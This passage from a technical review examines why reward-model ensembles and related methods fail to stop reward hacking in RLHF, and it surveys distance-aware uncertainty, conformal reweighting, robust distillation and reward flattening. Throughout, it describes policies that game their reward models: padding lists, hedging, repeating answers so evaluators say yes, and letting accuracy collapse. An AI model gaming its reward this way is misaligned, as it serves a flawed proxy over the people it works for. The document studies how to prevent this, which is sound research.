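*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* appears to contradict this pessimism. It proves that, as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward approaches the true reward it would have achieved with a perfect reward model. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of ensemble members, so quadrupling the ensemble's size halves the bound.

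The theorem assumes, however, that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average equals the true reward. In the notation used here, c is zero. The proof needs this when it computes the mean squared distance between the ensemble's reward and the true one, because errors that average zero cancel between members and leave σ²/m, where σ² is the mean squared error of a single model. If we allow a shared error, the same calculation gives

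average of c² + Var(u)/m

with both terms averaged over the starting policy's outputs. More members shrink only the second term. The policy then converges to the best policy for q + c, which is the wrong reward. The paper acknowledges the assumption and leaves systematic bias to future work.

A shared error does so much damage when the KL penalty is weak partly because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two equally good responses start out equally likely, and every reward model overrates one of them by half a point. The optimal policy then produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other when λ is 0.5, about 148 times as often when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when λ is 0.05.

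*Theoretical Limits* also describes how preference data can leave such an error uncorrected. Suppose some answers use a search tool and others come from memory, and annotators only compare answers within each group. A reward model could add ten points to every answer in one group without changing its predictions on the training pairs. The penalty that balances each pair of scores around zero would not fix this, because it tends to give both groups the same average score even if one is much better. Every ensemble member trained this way could therefore make the same mistake.

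### Evaluators from different developers

The members of the pretrain ensembles shared preference data, an architecture, and a source of pretraining text. The four evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* had less in common, since they came from different developers, but the policy still learned to exploit them. Each was given a solution to a mathematics problem and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes".

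The ensemble made the reward smoother than a single evaluator did but did not prevent the late collapse in accuracy. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. In single-evaluator runs, such patterns included repeating the final answer many times and declaring it the only logical conclusion. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes.

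None of these evaluators had been finetuned on a common set of preferences for the experiment, so shared annotations are not the only possible source of shared error. The test is weak evidence about ensembles in general because one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, and because the researchers used only the average score. With an average, high scores from the other evaluators could outweigh one evaluator's low score, which using the minimum might have prevented.

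Giving the evaluator a small amount of outside information did far more to prevent the collapse. In further runs with a single evaluator, the researchers included the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts. When 10% of the prompts included it, accuracy remained stable through extended training, and when 1% did, accuracy declined only slightly.

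## What Eisenstein and co-authors propose instead

At the end of *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that future research use ways of estimating uncertainty that "explicitly represent distributional shift from the preference annotations". They cite two methods, from papers published in 2005 and 2019, but tested neither, and neither paper concerns language models. In later papers, Eisenstein and several of the same co-authors tried two other remedies: training against a family of reward models, and flattening high scores.

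### Uncertainty that grows with distance

An ensemble infers uncertainty from disagreement, which can be low far from the training data. A distance-aware estimate instead depends on how close a response is to those the annotators judged. The 2005 paper, *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani), has this property. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to receive similar values. Before any comparisons arrive, each response has an expected score of zero and a variance of one, and the scores of responses a and b have the correlation

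K(a, b) = exp(−κ‖a − b‖²/2)

Here a and b are lists of numbers describing the responses, and κ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After training, the variance of a new response y is

K(y, y) − kᵀ(C + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k

where k holds the correlations between y and each training response, C holds those among the training responses, and Λ reflects how much the comparisons reveal about the scores. The first term is the original variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. Far from the data, every entry of k approaches zero, so the variance returns to one. The expected score returns to zero as well, so the predicted preference between two very unfamiliar responses is close to 50%.

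In the simplest case, with κ = 1 and a single training response whose score is known exactly, the variance rises from 0.63 at distance 1 to 0.98 at distance 2. The five reward models in the earlier length example instead became more confident as summaries grew longer than any the annotators had seen.

A Gaussian process requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of distinct training responses, though approximations can reduce it. Measuring the distance between responses is a harder problem, because it requires turning each text into numbers so that responses of different quality end up far apart. A neural network can do this, but it may place an unfamiliar text next to a familiar one, and the Gaussian process would then assign low uncertainty to both.

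Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested a modern version. They used the method from Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper on distance awareness, which limits how far the network can distort distances and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that complicate ensembles. It then divides the prediction by

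u = √(1 + s · φᵀVφ)

where φ describes the pair, V is the uncertainty left after training and s is a scaling constant. A large u pulls the predicted preference towards 50%.

The model's average uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks than on its training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Xu and colleagues sent the uncertain pairs to a stronger language model as a judge. On the hard part of one benchmark, where style can mislead, a leading conventional reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the judge DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9%. Sending the judge uncertain pairs improved both accuracy and the policies trained on the resulting rewards more than sending it the same number of random pairs.

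This is close to what Eisenstein and colleagues proposed, but part of the benefit comes from the judge, which adds information missing from the preference data. The benchmark results also do not show whether a policy trained for a long time would find bad responses that the network incorrectly treats as familiar.

### Reweighting old annotations for a new policy

The 2019 paper builds on conformal prediction, which attaches a margin of error to any model's predictions. Researchers run the model on labelled examples it did not train on, record the errors, and use roughly their 90th percentile as the margin. If new examples come from the same source, the margin covers the true answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

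Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend this to cases where the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Each labelled example receives the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the old data

Errors on examples that resemble the new data therefore count for more. The method also gives the new input a weight and assigns that weight to an infinite error. If it exceeds 10% of the total weight, the 90% margin becomes infinite, which means the old data cannot support an estimate.

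They tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. After they shifted the inputs, the ordinary 90% margin covered only 82.2% of the true values, and reweighting raised this to 90.8%. They had created the shift themselves, so they knew the weights exactly.

The weights are a serious obstacle for language models. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. If a new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Suppose one of 1,000 labelled responses has a weight of 17,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then gives about 1.1. Computing the weights also requires the probabilities from the model that wrote the labelled responses, which developers may not have. Conformal prediction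 also needs a true score for each response, but annotators usually supply only comparisons.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also says that the main barrier to practical use is the difficulty of computing such quantities in high-dimensional spaces. *Range-GRPO* (2026) works around this difficulty by sorting responses into a small number of "judgment states" and reweighting the states instead of the texts. This assumes that the distribution of true rewards within each state stays about the same when the policy changes. A policy could break that assumption by learning a trick that the states don't capture.

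### Why the KL penalty is not enough

The KL penalty also measures a distance, but from the starting policy instead of the annotated responses. It leaves the reward model's errors in place and can do little to stop a policy from acquiring a habit. Suppose the starting policy answers with a list 8% of the time, and training raises this to 50% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is only about 0.61, well below the limit of 3.2 for best-of-64. With λ = 0.05, this change is optimal if the reward models overrate lists by just 0.12 points. A λ high enough to prevent this change would also block real improvements of the same size.

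Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a related objection to methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the starting one. They consider such methods too conservative for penalizing unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They instead lower each response's score according to how atypical it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use its squared prediction error as the penalty.

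The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chooses among 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and BBH-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

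Subtracting the penalty helps on all three benchmarks. But on the two that the small network had not trained on, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response works better, so much of the penalty's gain there seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty measures distance from the starting model's own responses, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The experiment is therefore only a partial test of the 2023 proposal, and it covers best-of-n but not RLHF.

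*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) connects such penalties to worst-case reasoning. Suppose the reward is a linear function of a response's features h, measured from their average. Now consider every linear reward that nearly agrees with the learned one on the starting model's outputs, with the variance of the difference at most B. The least favourable of these lowers the response's score by

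√B · √(hᵀM⁻¹h)

where M is the covariance of the features on those outputs. If length is the only feature, a summary ten standard deviations longer than average loses 10√B points. A reward that rises steadily with length grows at the same pace, so the penalty stops the policy from adding words only if B is large enough.

### Training against a family of reward models

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), including Eisenstein, apply worst-case reasoning to an explicit set of reward models. The paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, starts from a weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If annotators judge each pair only once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between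 the preferred and the rejected response. This pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero, but the preferred response's probability only has to stay above zero. The policy can therefore be optimal under DPO's loss even if it almost always produces responses that never appeared in the data.

Distillation gives the policy a finite target. For a reward model r, it minimizes the average of

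[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − λ log(π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x) / (π(y₂|x) π_ref(y₁|x)))]²

where π_ref is the starting model and λ plays the same role as in RLHF. If r scores y₁ one point above y₂ and λ is 0.5, the loss is zero when training has multiplied the odds of y₁ over y₂ by e², or about 7.4. Going further increases the loss. If the pairs covered every possible response, this would produce the same policy as RLHF with r, including any reward hacking that r encourages.

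To guard against errors in r, Fisch and colleagues replace it with a set S of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable member:

max over π, min over r in S: E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Subtracting the starting model's average reward cancels constant differences between the reward models. *Helping or Herding?* takes the lowest score for each response, while this method measures the policy's average performance under each reward model and takes the lowest result.

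S must contain at least one good proxy for the true reward, or optimizing for the worst case offers no protection. But if S is too broad, any change to the policy will score worse under some member of S, so the policy will stay close to where it started. Fisch and colleagues therefore want the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

More pessimistic arithmetic cannot make up for a missing good proxy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and a penalty on variance are all limits or approximations of

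−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where E averages over the plausible rewards for one response. Adding a shared error c to every reward raises the result by exactly c, whatever the value of λ.

Fisch and colleagues tested their method on TL;DR summaries with a planted length bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model to stand in for human judgment and relabelled the data with it. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each set they trained five reward models, on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. They compared the policies their method produced with those from DPO and from IPO, a variant designed to be more robust.

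Cases in which shorter summaries usually won were hard because the oracle tends to prefer longer ones. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model ensemble generally did best. Distilling a single reward model worked best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. On data that favoured short summaries, the ensemble member that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias, which suggests that the ensemble succeeded because some members did not share the error in the training data.

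The researchers could include such members because they knew the bias concerned length. Without a planted bias, the gain was small. On Helpfulness, the ensemble's policy won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.2% for DPO. Distilling a single reward model achieved 65.6%, so using an ensemble added almost nothing. An ensemble of checkpoints saved during one reward model's training, which required no knowledge of the bias, gave no gain.

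Eisenstein and colleagues discovered the tendency to write lists only by inspecting the trained policies' outputs. Once developers know of such a tendency, they could build a new ensemble around it, if the preference data contained enough comparisons that favor it and enough that go against it. The method is therefore better suited to fixing a known reward hack than to preventing an unknown one.

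### Flattening high scores

Another approach is to limit how much a policy can gain from an inflated score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, with Eisenstein again a co-author, replace the reward r with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. For helpfulness, they use an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. Well below that level, u rises almost one for one with r. Above it, u levels off and can never exceed zero.

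Suppose the reward model gives one response a 99% chance of beating the reference and another a 99.9% chance. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the second response over the first by a factor of about 10 under the raw reward, but only 1.01 under the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

The transformation also reduces the effect of some shared errors. In the earlier example, overrating one of two equally good responses by half a point made it 148 times as likely as the other at λ = 0.1. If the true scores are both two points above the reference, the transformation reduces this to 1.6 times. If they are two points below it, the overrated response is still about 70 times as likely. A reward hack that makes a poor response look good therefore still raises the transformed reward substantially,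 but pushing an already high score further adds little.

In RLHF, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every KL divergence, according to both a T5-XXL judge and PaLM-2. Policies also produced far fewer lists in the helpfulness task. In the harmlessness task, they told users less often to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

Both parts of the transformation are necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without first subtracting a reference score for each prompt made results worse, because the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

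In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead address small differences in score. Nagpal, a core contributor to *Helping or Herding?*, is a co-author. They show that reward models are often oversensitive, scoring equally good responses differently. When the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, though both answers are correct. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win. A policy can learn to exploit such differences, even though they may look like noise.

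Their remedy uses Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods that Eisenstein and colleagues suspected would miss shared errors. They use four runs at a dropout rate of 2% to estimate how much each score varies. They then group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set threshold, and use each group's rank as the reward. Dropout is used to decide which score differences are too small to count, so it does not have to recognize unfamiliar text.

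They averaged two measures on a benchmark of questions with several right answers: how often a reward model ranks better responses higher, and how often it treats equally good ones as tied. Grouping raised the average for all four reward models, including from 70.8 to 74.9 for one and from 69.2 to 80.6 for another, but the second model's correct rankings fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Averaging the four dropout runs, which imitates an ensemble with less computation, did not help.

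They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without grouping, using four reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they found no significant decline in the other 14. In one of those 14, however, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with one reward model, because one of three runs learned to answer the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The drop did not count as significant because the results varied so much between runs. Grouping also made training about 15% slower.

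Viswanathan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. They built preference data in which 80% of the comparisons favoured correct answers and 20% favoured the answer with hedging words such as "possibly" over an equally correct one. With the raw reward, the policy hedged more and more and its accuracy declined. Grouping curbed both effects because the preference for hedging was weak compared with the preference for correct answers. But if every reward model overrates a padded list by more than the threshold, the list still ends up in a higher group than the good answer.
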